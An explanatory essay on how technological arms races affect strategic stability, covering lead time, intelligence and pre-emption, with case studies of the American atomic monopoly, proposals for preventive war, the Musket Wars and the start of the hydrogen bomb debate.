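# How Technological Arms Races Affect Strategic Stability: Lead Time, Intelligence and Pre-emption

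## Strategic stability, lead time and the dispute over technology races

An arms race is a peacetime competition in which two states or coalitions keep adding to their armaments in response to each other. In his classic account, *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) distinguished quantitative races, in which states build more of the weapons they already have, from qualitative races, in which they replace those weapons with new and better kinds. A technological arms race is a qualitative one. Britain and France had such a race over steam warships and ironclads in the 1850s and 1860s. The United States and the Soviet Union had a longer one after 1945, moving from atomic to hydrogen bombs and from bombers to missiles. The major powers now compete over hypersonic missiles, anti-satellite weapons and artificial intelligence.

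Scholars have disagreed since the 1950s about whether technological arms races make war more likely. A new weapon can restore a balance that had begun to tilt, but it can also give its owner a reason to attack while the advantage lasts, or give the other side a reason to attack before the advantage arrives. Much depends on the lead (how much time one state is ahead in developing the technology), diffusion (the technology's spread to other states through research, purchase, imitation or espionage) and the intelligence balance (which side knows more about the other's programmes, and by how much).

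### Deterrence and the two parts of stability

Deterrence is the use of a threat to persuade an opponent not to act. Nuclear powers deter each other by threatening retaliation, which works only if their weapons can survive an attack. A first strike is a nuclear attack that opens a war, and a second strike is the victim's retaliation with its surviving weapons. A state has second-strike capability when enough of its forces would survive a first strike to do unacceptable damage in return. The main danger to that capability is counterforce, the weapons and plans aimed at an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities.

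These ideas took more than a decade to settle. In 1946, as Michael Gerson recounts in Colby and Gerson (2013), *Strategic Stability*, the strategist Bernard Brodie treated the atomic bomb as a threat to cities and saw little use in a surprise attack, since no victory would be worth the retaliation. William Borden, whose book came out within weeks of Brodie's, expected an aerial duel in which each side attacked the other's nuclear forces and a well-planned surprise could decide the war. Brodie's view holds only if retaliation is certain. In the late 1950s, Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, published by RAND, challenged the common belief that deterrence is automatic once both sides can deliver nuclear weapons. The word "stable" came into the debate from elementary physics, where a stable equilibrium recovers from a disturbance and an unstable one quickly breaks down.

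Strategic stability has never had a single agreed definition. In its most useful narrow sense, it means that no state gains by striking first in a crisis (crisis stability) or by rushing to build new weapons (arms-race stability). Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, also counts protection against accidents and false alarms as part of crisis stability. One of his examples shows that a technology's effect on stability depends heavily on how a state deploys it. When a missile in a fixed silo carries several warheads, an attacker can hope to destroy all of them with one or two of its own, which gives it a reason to strike first. The same warheads on a submarine that nobody can find give an attacker much less reason to do so, though they may still make the other side fear an overwhelming attack.

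Pre-emption means striking because an enemy attack seems imminent. Preventive war means attacking when no enemy attack is imminent, because the rival will probably be stronger later, and it covers limited strikes as well as full-scale war. Admiral Tirpitz, who built the German fleet before the First World War, feared a preventive attack during what he called the "danger zone", the years in which his navy would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to resist it. According to Huntington, British ministers never seriously considered attacking, but senior figures talked about it enough to cause periodic scares in Germany.

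Survivable forces greatly reduce the incentive for pre-emption. Schelling recalls in his foreword to Colby and Gerson that when the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate he was pleased to see the Soviets protecting their missiles, some senators asked why he did not prefer them open to attack. McNamara answered that Moscow would consider attacking only if it believed itself vulnerable to an American strike. Preventive war is harder to avert because it arises from a commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, since its leaders may mean the promise but cannot bind their successors.

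### Fear of surprise and the security dilemma

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two states that both prefer peace could frighten each other into war. His illustration is a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would be content for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or thinks that the other thinks so. Schelling modelled the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Let peace be worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack *h*, suffering one −*h*, and a simultaneous attack 0. Suppose both know that there is some probability *P* that the other will attack without good reason, through irrationality or error. Holding fire is then the better choice as long as *P* is below 1 − *h*. Schelling had expected each side's fear to steadily raise the other's,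 but he found that the fears do not compound below this threshold. Once either side's threshold is passed, both attack. A breakthrough in counterforce weapons lowers the threshold by raising *h*. If *h* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the risk of an irrational attack that a state can tolerate drops from one in two to one in ten.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examined the slower process by which peaceful states come to feel threatened. In the security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. The dilemma's severity depends on whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis split the second question into two parts.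 The first, whether a dollar spent on defence offsets more or less than a dollar spent on attack, governs arms races. The other, whether it is better to strike or to absorb a blow with the forces already in hand, governs crises. Where attack has the advantage in both respects, a state cannot wait for unambiguous evidence that its rival is building new weapons.

Schelling's calculation gives peace the same value however the military balance is moving. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis noted that the early writers on arms control had left out what states expect to happen if peace continues. A government that expects to be at a rival's mercy in ten years values those ten years of peace less, and may find attack attractive even if it fears no immediate attack. Making missiles harder to destroy only partly removes this preventive motive.

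### The timing rule

Jervis's remark about waiting for evidence can be made exact by comparing lead time with warning time. Lead time is the time from deciding to develop a weapon, or a counter to one, to having it in service. Warning time is the time from detecting a rival's programme to its weapon becoming usable. A state can safely wait for evidence only if its warning time is at least as long as the lead time of its counter.

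Suppose a rival's new weapon takes eight years to develop and a state's intelligence services detect the programme at the end of year three, which leaves five years of warning. If the counter takes six years and the state starts work immediately, it will have the counter in service at the end of year nine, after a year of exposure. To be ready in time, it must begin by the end of year two, a year before it detects the programme, so it has to act on a guess about what the rival might be doing.

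An extra year of warning has the same effect as cutting a year from the counter's lead time, and in the example either one closes the gap. A government can therefore spend on satellites and spies or on engineering. It can also do part of the engineering early. If it carries out the first two years of research on the counter as a precaution and then stops, the remaining lead time is four years, and it can wait for detection and still have a year to spare. However, the rival may see the research and be unable to tell that it will stop.

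Warning time should also be counted from when a government has evidence it will act on, which is rarely the first report. Huntington describes governments misjudging such reports. In 1914 the German army estimated that the French had 121,000 more men than it did, while the French estimated that the Germans had 134,000 more than they did. In 1909 Britain authorised four extra battleships in response to a German building programme that turned out not to exist. In the 1930s the Baldwin government, anxious to save money, was reluctant to believe accurate reports of the German air build-up. If officials in the worked example spend two of their five years of warning arguing over what they have seen, they have three years left to respond.

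Some technologies give far more warning than others. Chyba contrasts missile defence with cyber weapons and government-held advances in AI. A state cannot make missile defence even minimally credible without tests that its rivals can watch, whereas the other two may stay unknown until someone uses them, and perhaps afterwards. He argues that states tend to plan for the worst case when an advance is likely to be invisible. If both sides are in that position, each must start work on countermeasures based on suspicion, and each will treat the other's precautions as the evidence it lacked. Arms-race stability can therefore fail even if neither government wants superiority.

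The danger of missing a deadline for a counter depends on how vulnerable a state is to surprise attack. Jervis wrote that states that a surprise attack cannot destroy have a margin of time and error, and need not react to the first ambiguous sign of menace. A year without a counter is uncomfortable for such a state but could be fatal for one with a small and exposed force. Much of the dispute over whether races in quality or races in numbers are more dangerous stems from this difference.

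### Huntington's case for races in quality

Huntington held that, where grievances are roughly equal, an arms race is less likely to end in war the longer it lasts and the more qualitative it is. He compared a quantitative race to a marathon of unknown length. One side eventually pulls ahead through greater resources and determination, and the side about to fall behind may resort to war. He compared a qualitative race to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line. Every new weapon devalues the older weapons in which the leader was ahead, so the rivals keep returning to rough equality, which he thought made war less likely.

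Huntington thought recent experience gave almost no basis for the fear that someone would win one of the dashes by a decisive margin. He argued that scientists working separately on the same problem tend to reach the same answer at about the same time. Moving a weapon from design to quantity production then takes years, during which word leaks out and the rival starts a programme of its own. In terms of the timing rule, he was claiming that warning time is normally long enough. His evidence from the nuclear race was that the Soviet lag shrank from four years for the atomic bomb to, by his reckoning, ten months for a hydrogen weapon, and that by 1957 there was no clear gap in long-range missiles. He treated the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as an exception, the product of a weapon carried over from an earlier war against other enemies.

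His best case is the ironclad. France launched its first in November 1859 and Britain in December 1860. By May 1861 France had fifteen built or under construction and Britain had seven, and from 1860 to 1865 the French equalled or surpassed the Royal Navy in the type of ship that now mattered most. France did not use its brief lead, and no war followed. By 1866 Britain was ahead again, nineteen to thirteen.

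Huntington also argued that the two kinds of race affect domestic politics differently. A quantitative race takes money and men from civilian life every year, so governments have to stir up hostility to justify the sacrifice, until the public finds the tension worse than the risk of war. In a qualitative race, new weapons mostly take money from old ones. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships, and fell again in the years after the Dreadnought, the all-big-gun battleship of 1906. The competition is between scientists and small specialist firms, and most of the population need not be involved. Huntington added that if a state in a qualitative race stops innovating and starts to multiply the weapons it has, it probably intends to fight soon.

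Huntington also held that the danger of war is highest in the opening phase of a race, when the challenged state must decide how to respond, and he described qualitative races as "always beginning, never ending". Together, these claims imply that a qualitative race should keep recreating its most dangerous phase, which is in tension with the rest of this account. His answer, as far as he gives one, is that each side's political goal, a particular ratio of strength, stays the same whatever the weapon, and each has grown used to the other's efforts. That may be true of battleships, but it is less reassuring where a new weapon changes what a surprise attack could achieve, because equality then offers little protection. Two equal missile forces may each be able to destroy the other on the ground, in which case both sides would have a high *h* in Schelling's game. Some breakthroughs also do not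 need years of production, because better guidance or sensors can make weapons already in service far more dangerous.

### Intriligator and Brito's case for numbers

The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito came close to the opposite conclusion in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (1984). They built a dynamic model of a missile war between two nuclear states and found that an arms race could lead to either peace or war, depending on the forces each side had at the start and the end. They also found that a disarming race could lead to war and that a qualitative race can promote crisis instability.

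A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each side has *M* missiles, each attacking missile destroys an average of *f* enemy missiles, and a state needs *R* surviving missiles to do unacceptable damage. An attack by the whole opposing force leaves *M* − *fM*, so the two sides deter each other when *M*(1 − *f*) is at least *R*. If *R* is 100 and *f* is 0.5, then 200 missiles each are just enough. Building up to 1,000 leaves 500 survivors, while disarming from 1,000 to 150 leaves 75 and puts both sides in danger. A qualitative race changes *f*. If better accuracy raises it to 0.9, a force of 200 keeps only 20 missiles, though a force of 1,000 still keeps the required 100. Once *f* passes 1, as it can when one missile carries several accurate warheads, an equal build-up of any size leaves both sides vulnerable.

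Large arsenals therefore work as insurance against a breakthrough. Suppose an advance raises the share of weapons that a first strike would destroy from 70 to 95 per cent. A state with 1,000 weapons would then have 50 surviving weapons instead of 300, and a state with 100 would have 5 instead of 30. If twenty weapons would do unacceptable damage, both states could deter an attack before the advance, but only the state with the larger arsenal could do so after it. The smaller state now has reason to fear every crisis, and its rival has a new reason to strike.

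Schelling had already made a related argument against setting limits on missiles too low. He supposed that a state needs 100 missiles to survive and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. The attacker must then fire just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. The number of attacking missiles needed per target rises with the size of the target force, so a fixed 95 per cent understates the protection that numbers give when an attacker has to hit weapons one by one. For other breakthroughs, the fixed figure overstates that protection. A sensor that could find every submarine of a given type would threaten thirty of them almost as badly as ten, and an attack that silenced the command system would leave the surviving missiles without orders. Variety protects a state better than numbers in such cases.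 A state that holds 1,000 weapons as protection could also use them to strike, which revives the security dilemma.

The sociologist Thomas Mayer made the main published criticism of the model. In *Arms Races and War Initiation* (1986), he argued that its results rest on questionable assumptions about when a state would launch or be deterred from a nuclear attack, and about the nature of nuclear war. He built two sets of alternatives. In most of them, an arms race was unlikely to produce a stable peace, and in at least one, mutual deterrence might not be possible. He considered near-complete disarmament hazardous if security means the ability to inflict painful retribution, but argued that mutual cuts to moderate levels should not raise the chance of war and may well lower it. Intriligator and Brito replied in *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model* (1986) that the results of any theoretical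 model depend entirely on its assumptions and can change dramatically when those assumptions change.

If, as that reply concedes, the conclusion depends on *f*, *R* and what a frightened government would do, the model alone gives little support to the general claim that larger arsenals bring peace. The point about breakthroughs is more robust because it assumes only that a state is more tempted to strike when it expects less retaliation. It is also compatible with much of Huntington's argument. He was mainly explaining how years of competition push governments and publics towards war, while Intriligator and Brito were asking what happens once missiles are ready to fire. A qualitative race might limit spending and hostility for a decade and still leave both sides in a worse position in a crisis.

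### Glaser: whether the build-up fits the threat

*When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (Glaser, 2004) asks whether a build-up is the best way for a particular state to protect itself in the situation it faces, a question the political scientist Charles Glaser thought mattered more than the variable both sides had focused on. If the state's security environment requires more arms, arming is its best policy, even though the build-up might provoke a war. If it does not, the build-up and the resulting race leave the state less secure, and these mistaken races are the ones that make war unnecessarily likely. On this view, neither the hydrogen bomb nor the ironclad is inherently safe or dangerous, because that depends on the state's alternatives, including restraint, and on what it could reasonably have known.

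This position falls between two older schools, one that expects arms to increase a rival's fear and one that expects them to deter a rival's ambition. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) makes the choice between them depend on the kind of opponent a state faces. The standard prescription against a greedy state is deterrence through strength and resolve. Against an insecure state, policymakers have to consider the security dilemma, because the same build-up can deepen the fear that motivates their opponent. This test is sensible but hard for intelligence services to apply. In the worked example, the government had to commit itself by year two, a year before it could detect the rival's programme, let alone judge whether greed or fear lay behind it.

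## The American atomic monopoly and the case for preventive war, 1945–1954

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other state had one for the next four years. Huntington treats this monopoly as an exception among qualitative arms races. It is the clearest case of a state that held a vitally important weapon, expected a hostile rival to copy it, and could have gone to war to prevent that. Some American officers and officials proposed preventive war between 1945 and 1954, but two presidents refused.

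The United States had few atomic bombs at first. According to figures the US government later declassified, it had 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. By June 1950 it had nearly 300, and more than 260 aircraft that could carry them to Soviet targets.

### Estimates of the first Soviet bomb

Early guesses about the length of the American lead varied widely. According to War on the Rocks, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb, predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build one, and President Truman thought it would never succeed. Intelligence analysts expected it to succeed much sooner. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their forecasts from 1946 onwards, and Burr (2009) adds two from the summer and autumn of 1949.

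| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950, on worst-case assumptions | None given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Soviets had only one way of making bomb fuel | Mid-1953 |
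| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | Not recorded | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. This was ten months before the earliest date that the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, had described to Truman as "remotely possible", and almost four years before the date he thought most probable. The last forecast in the table was made three weeks after the test.

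Western analysts could see very little of the Soviet programme. The Soviet interior ministry ran it at closed sites deep inside the country, and Soviet scientists had stopped publishing useful research. The analysts therefore based their estimate of the Soviet timetable on the American project and treated uranium as the main constraint. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's high-grade ore, which contained 50 per cent uranium or more, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent. Pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviets could not find enough ore to run a large programme quickly. But they were already mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts did not know about.

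Better evidence came in January 1947, when a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal, and a later shipping manifest showed it going to a uranium plant near Moscow. Steury reports that the calcium could have been used to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. By June 1947 analysts had inferred that the Soviets were building two large plutonium reactors, but they discounted the finding because the known ore reserves could not feed reactors of that size. American intelligence had a strong clue more than two years before the first Soviet test, but gained no warning time because nobody with authority over the forecast would act on it.

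Espionage explains part of the surprise. Soviet agents had penetrated the Manhattan Project, and Britain arrested one of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, some months after the test. The first Soviet device yielded about 22 kilotons and, according to Lobner's *CIA's 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet's First Nuclear Test*, may have closely resembled the Nagasaki bomb. Lavrenti Beria, the secret-police chief in charge of the Soviet project, evidently hoped so. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* reports that he telephoned a colleague who had watched American tests in 1946 to ask whether the explosion had looked the same.

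Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. The American forecast was wrong by almost four years, so espionage accounts for at most about half of the error. Without espionage, the Soviets would probably have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, still well before the date Washington thought most likely. They also knew after Hiroshima that a bomb would work, which no security measure could have kept from them.

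The Americans learned of the Soviet test from its fallout. On 3 September 1949 a weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris on special filters. This set off the 112th alert in a detection system that had been running routinely only since the spring. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. Government and contract laboratories analysed further air samples, the navy found debris in rainwater, and Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. The Soviet leaders had not known that the Americans could detect a test, and had hoped to keep theirs secret so that Washington would not have a reason to speed up its own weapons work. Throughout, they had known far more about the American programme than the Americans had known about theirs.

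### The proposals to attack first

American planners in these years assumed that a war with the Soviet Union would be total and that they would open it with an atomic air offensive. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, traces this idea through war plans from Pincher in 1946 to Crankshaft in 1948, and argues that the military was thinking mainly about how to win such a war and only secondarily about how to deter one. If bombers would always get through, as most airmen believed, the obvious defence was to destroy them on the ground.

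Gentile uses "preventive war" for everything that followed from this reasoning, though some of it was closer to pre-emption. In December 1947 a board under Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported on the previous year's atomic tests at Bikini. It concluded that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence, and that the United States must be ready to use them before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, bracketed these paragraphs so that Truman would consider them carefully, and acknowledged that the decision was political. The defence secretary, James Forrestal, noted that the proposal would make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack that had not yet happened.

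Other advocates went further. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, had argued in an official report on the bombing of Japan that an enemy commits an overt act of war when it builds a force meant for America's eventual destruction. By that definition, any serious arms race is already a war, and the state that is ahead may strike at any time. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, a member of the Bikini board, also called for a preventive war with atomic weapons. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech in Boston that the country should be willing to pay even "the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him from his post.

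The military's own studies gave little support to these proposals. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs predicted that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will to fight, and might even strengthen it. The historian David Holloway notes that the Joint Chiefs' next emergency war plan incorporated the committee's finding that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union.

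Truman never adopted preventive war as policy. He wrote in his memoirs that many in the military had favoured it and that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". But in June 1946 he had written himself a note about building up a stock of atomic bombs, dropping one on Stalin and setting up "a free world".

Proposals for preventive war continued after the American atomic monopoly ended. Vermont Public's *Preempt or Prevent* recounts that in 1953 a committee under James Doolittle, a retired air force general, recommended giving the Soviet Union two years to reach nuclear terms with the United States or face attack. President Eisenhower quickly rejected the idea. In spring 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs briefed him on a proposal to deliberately bring on a war before the Soviets had enough hydrogen bombs to seriously threaten the American mainland. The army chief of staff,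 Matthew Ridgway, told him that this was contrary to every principle on which the nation had been founded. According to the newspaper report *U.S. Rejects Proposal For Preventive War*, Eisenhower told a press conference that August that preventive war against the Communist powers was ridiculous and impossible.

### Why a declining leader might fight

The advocates were describing a commitment problem, though none of them used the term. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), points out that because war is wasteful, two states could always do better by dividing whatever is in dispute roughly as a war would, without fighting. He asks what could stop them from reaching such a bargain even if both understand the situation perfectly.

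Suppose that one state is weak today but will be strong enough next year to demand a better settlement, and that nothing will prevent it from doing so. It would promise now to ask for no more than its present share, since that might prevent an attack, but no court or government can enforce promises between states. The most it can do is make large concessions immediately. If everything it can concede today is worth less to its rival than a war fought while the rival is still stronger, the rival will attack.

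In Fearon's account, preventive war does not require either side to be greedy, deceived or uncertain about the other. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it never expects its rival to attack. Burr notes that the Soviet bomb emboldened Stalin to support the North Korean invasion of the South in 1950, which gave that fear some substance. Fearon also suggests that the rising state might avoid war by giving up some of the sources of its future strength. In the 1940s, the Soviets would have had to stop work on the bomb and the Americans would have needed a way to verify this, but American analysts could not even establish how much uranium the Soviets were mining.

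In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that a large and rapid shift in power is essential to the mechanism behind preventive war, pre-emptive attacks where striking first brings a great advantage, and disputes over territory that will make its owner stronger. A slow shift is less dangerous because the rising state can compensate its rival a little at a time. Powell also argues that a state may go to war for a separate reason: it expects the permanent cost of deterring an enemy to exceed the cost of trying to eliminate the threat.

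### Bas and Coe's model

In the standard models both sides know exactly when power will shift. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, made the date a matter of chance, as it is when a state is waiting for a rival's scientists to succeed. Their leader, A, has a new weapon, and the laggard, B, does not. In each period the two bargain over how to divide a benefit worth 1, and either may go to war instead. The winner of a war keeps the whole benefit for ever, and both sides go on paying for the damage. After each peaceful period there is some chance that B acquires the weapon. The condition for war uses these quantities:

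- *p10* is the leader's chance of winning a war while it alone has the weapon.
- *p11* is its chance of winning once both sides have the weapon.
- *cA* and *cB* are the costs of war to the leader and the laggard in each period, as shares of the benefit.
- *λ* is the laggard's chance of acquiring the weapon in any one period.
- *δ* is what a benefit one period from now is worth today, as a fraction of its full value.
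- *k* is δ/(1 − δ), the present value of receiving 1 in every future period.

The leader attacks when

*p10* − *cA* + *kλ*(*p10* − *p11*) > 1 + *kλ*(*cA* + *cB*).

The condition compares war with the best peace the laggard could offer. Under that peace, the laggard gives up the entire benefit until it has the weapon, so the leader receives 1 per period. Once it has the weapon, the laggard is stronger and leaves the leader only *p11* + *cB*, the largest share the leader can hold without making the laggard prefer war. Fighting now gives the leader an average of *p10* − *cA* in every period.

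If *p10* = 0.9, *p11* = 0.5, both costs are 0.05 and *δ* = 0.9, then *k* = 9. War is worth 0.85 per period, while peace is worth 1 per period during the monopoly and 0.55 afterwards. The leader therefore loses 0.15 in the current period by fighting and gains 0.30 in every period after the laggard would have succeeded. War is the better choice if 9*λ* × 0.30 > 0.15, which requires *λ* to be above about 5.6 per cent. The leader therefore attacks if it expects the laggard to succeed in less than 18 periods.

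Doubling both costs to 0.10 makes war worth 0.80 and the later peace worth 0.60. The threshold rises to about 11 per cent, or an expected wait of 9 periods. If each side's cost reaches 0.20, the two costs add up to the whole loss of power (0.9 − 0.5), so the leader never attacks, however soon it expects the laggard to succeed. Bas and Coe thus show that a large shift in power can cause a war only if the leader also expects it soon.

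### Waiting, hiding and luck

A weapons programme gets closer to its goal as work proceeds, so Bas and Coe let *λ* rise over time instead of holding it constant. The leader now has a reason to delay, because each year without war spares it a year of costs and the risk of waiting is small in the early years. With the numbers above, it should hold off while the chance of success in the coming period is below 5.6 per cent, and attack in the first period when the chance is higher.

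That delay gives the laggard time to build the weapon first. Suppose a laggard without the weapon has a 1 per cent chance of getting it in the first year, and that this chance rises by one percentage point a year to 5 per cent in the fifth, then jumps to 10 per cent in the sixth. If the leader plans to attack at the start of the sixth year, there is a 14 per cent chance that the laggard will already have the weapon by then. An observer who saw only that outcome might conclude that the leader had never been willing to fight, even though it had planned to attack.

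The laggard can improve its odds of avoiding attack by hiding its progress. If the leader could watch every step, it would know when success was one period away and would have the strongest reason to attack then. Without any such information, it has to spread its guess over many years, and the chance it assigns to any one year may never be high enough to justify a war. Difficult technologies help the laggard because they allow more wrong turns and make the date harder to guess. Reassuring statements don't help, since a laggard would make them whether or not they were true. Inspections could reassure the leader, but a laggard would want them only if its progress was slow.

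This complicates the timing rule that more warning makes it safer to wait. In this model, the leading state can also use good intelligence to learn exactly when to attack, and poor intelligence can keep the peace by leaving that state unsure of the right moment.

Bas and Coe also show that war can break out before either side has the weapon, if both know it is coming and one is much more likely to get it first. A state may then attack partly because it expects a war later, once one side has the weapon and wants to keep its monopoly. Fearon's model excludes this motive because it assumes that power always shifts towards the same side. Bas and Coe's example is the Six-Day War of 1967, when Israel was far closer to a bomb than Egypt. Some historians argue that Israel attacked partly because it feared an Egyptian strike on its reactor at Dimona, but others strongly dispute this. Such wars should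 be rare when nobody can foresee the next technology, since most new weapons change the balance only modestly.

### Explanations of American restraint

Historians have usually explained American restraint by how difficult and destructive a war would have been. Bas and Coe attribute this view to Marc Trachtenberg, among others. The United States had demobilised most of its army, and the Soviets could have retaliated against Western Europe. The United States also had too few bombs and bombers for a country as large as the Soviet Union, and knew too little about the Soviet programme to destroy it with a limited strike. Even in 1950, the Joint Chiefs believed that Soviet forces could immediately overrun Western Europe, except possibly Spain, Portugal and Scandinavia, according to an official review excerpted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*.

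George Quester and Scott Silverstone reply that this does not explain why the United States did not prepare. After the Korean War began, the United States greatly strengthened its conventional forces and nuclear arsenal in about two years. It could have done the same between 1946 and 1948 if it had wanted the option of attacking. In their view, the real obstacle was moral. An unprovoked attack that killed millions of civilians would have violated American ideals, and officials did not believe the public would support it.

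Bas and Coe offer a third explanation, that American leaders thought they had time. If the Soviet bomb was unlikely before 1953, there was no reason to fight a war, or even to prepare for one, in 1947. On this reading, the Soviets were the lucky laggard in the model. The historian Michael Gordin, whom they cite, agrees that the expectation of a late Soviet bomb discouraged an attack, though he considers the lack of military readiness more important. Bas and Coe concede that they cannot use their model to determine which explanation is right.

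The years before August 1949 do not help distinguish between them either, because all three predict that the United States would wait. An official who thought a Soviet bomb only remotely possible by mid-1950 would probably not have put the risk for the coming year much above the 5.6 per cent of the worked example. The example's 90 per cent chance of victory also looks far too high, because the committee of May 1949 did not think an atomic offensive would defeat the Soviet Union. A lower chance of victory gives the leader less reason to attack. If *p10* falls to 0.7 and the other numbers stay the same, the leader attacks only when the laggard's chance of success is above 39 per cent per period. At 0.6 it never attacks.

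The period after the Soviet test is more revealing, because American leaders could no longer believe that a Soviet bomb was far off. Bas and Coe treat the detection of the test as the moment when the balance shifted, since the Soviets had waited to test until they had material for more bombs. But according to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. *NSC 68*, the April 1950 National Security Council review that led to the American build-up, estimated that the Soviets would need four or five years to acquire the means for a crippling surprise attack. American leaders therefore had a second window for preventive war, with a known deadline and a stockpile that was growing by hundreds of bombs. They did not use it, and belief in a distant Soviet bomb cannot explain why.

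The harm Washington expected from a war better explains this second refusal, though it expected so much partly because it overestimated Soviet strength. In October 1949 air force intelligence thought that Soviet bombers could already reach the north-western United States and return. The National Security Council judged that American atomic forces could deliver a powerful blow and "open the road to victory in a long war", a much weaker claim than that they could quickly disarm the Soviet Union. By 1954 the United States had many more weapons, but the Soviets could do much more damage in retaliation.

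The record contains a moral objection to preventive war, but its influence is hard to judge. Ridgway raised it directly with Eisenhower. It also seems to have shaped the language of the advocates, who redefined aggression or called a first strike retaliation so that the United States would not appear to have started the war. Concern for Soviet civilians had much less influence. Gentile notes that the 1947 war plan, Broiler, treated civilian suffering as a bonus. The objection was to starting a war, and it might have weakened if the military had been able to promise a quick victory.

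The material explanation, especially the doubt that an atomic attack would succeed, is therefore the strongest over the whole decade. The belief that there was time fills the gap that Quester and Silverstone found in it by explaining why a government that feared the Soviet bomb did so little to prepare before 1949, and why the build-up began so soon after the test.

### The Musket Wars

Muskets spread through New Zealand under nearly opposite conditions. In the early nineteenth century, European trading and whaling ships began to call regularly on the northern coast. The Maori tribes there obtained guns from them and raided tribes further south that had none. Earlier fighting between tribes had usually been local and brief, with few deaths, but the Musket Wars lasted almost thirty years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. Whole tribes fled, were enslaved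 or ceased to exist.

In Bas and Coe's interpretation of the case, each term in the model made war more likely. A tribe with muskets had an enormous advantage over one without, so it stood to lose much of its power once its rivals had them too. Tribes with muskets expected this to happen soon, because ships were visiting more often and would trade with anyone who had goods to offer. Nobody could predict where a ship would land, which ruled out any agreement to stay unarmed. Attacking was also easy, because muskets killed from a distance and the potato, another European import, gave war parties food that would keep on long expeditions. The northern tribes had a decisive weapon and little time, whereas the Americans of the 1940s expected to keep their monopoly for years and doubted that their weapon could win a war.

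The case fits the model well but does not prove that the motive was preventive. Muskets made conquest easy, and a tribe that wanted land and slaves would have had good reason to attack even if it expected to keep its advantage forever. In the model, such a tribe would accept concessions from its weaker neighbours, but real neighbours may refuse to concede everything, and a strong tribe may prefer to take what it wants by force. Bas and Coe infer the fear that muskets would spread from the pattern of trade, and they cite no statements by Maori leaders that would distinguish this fear from ordinary ambition.

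## The hydrogen bomb: whether the leader could have waited

After the first Soviet atomic test, American leaders had to decide whether to pursue a weapon that neither side yet knew how to build. A fission bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms of uranium or plutonium. A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb uses a fission explosion to fuse light atoms, chiefly deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion, so American scientists expected a bomb 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as those they had. It would devastate 20 to 100 times the area, so a country with few bombs and bombers could make up for its small numbers.

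From October 1949 to January 1950, a small group of officials and scientists secretly debated whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super". Much of the debate was about lead time, specifically whether the United States could hold back, detect a Soviet hydrogen bomb test, and still catch up before the Soviets could exploit their lead.

### The advice to hold back

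The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, asked its scientific advisers for an opinion. The General Advisory Committee (1949), led by Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, met on 29 and 30 October. None of the eight members present endorsed a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb, though they gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of producing one within five years. They noted that only a full test could show whether a design worked. They also wanted to speed up other nuclear work, including battlefield weapons and the "booster", a fission bomb that burns more efficiently because it contains a little fusion fuel.

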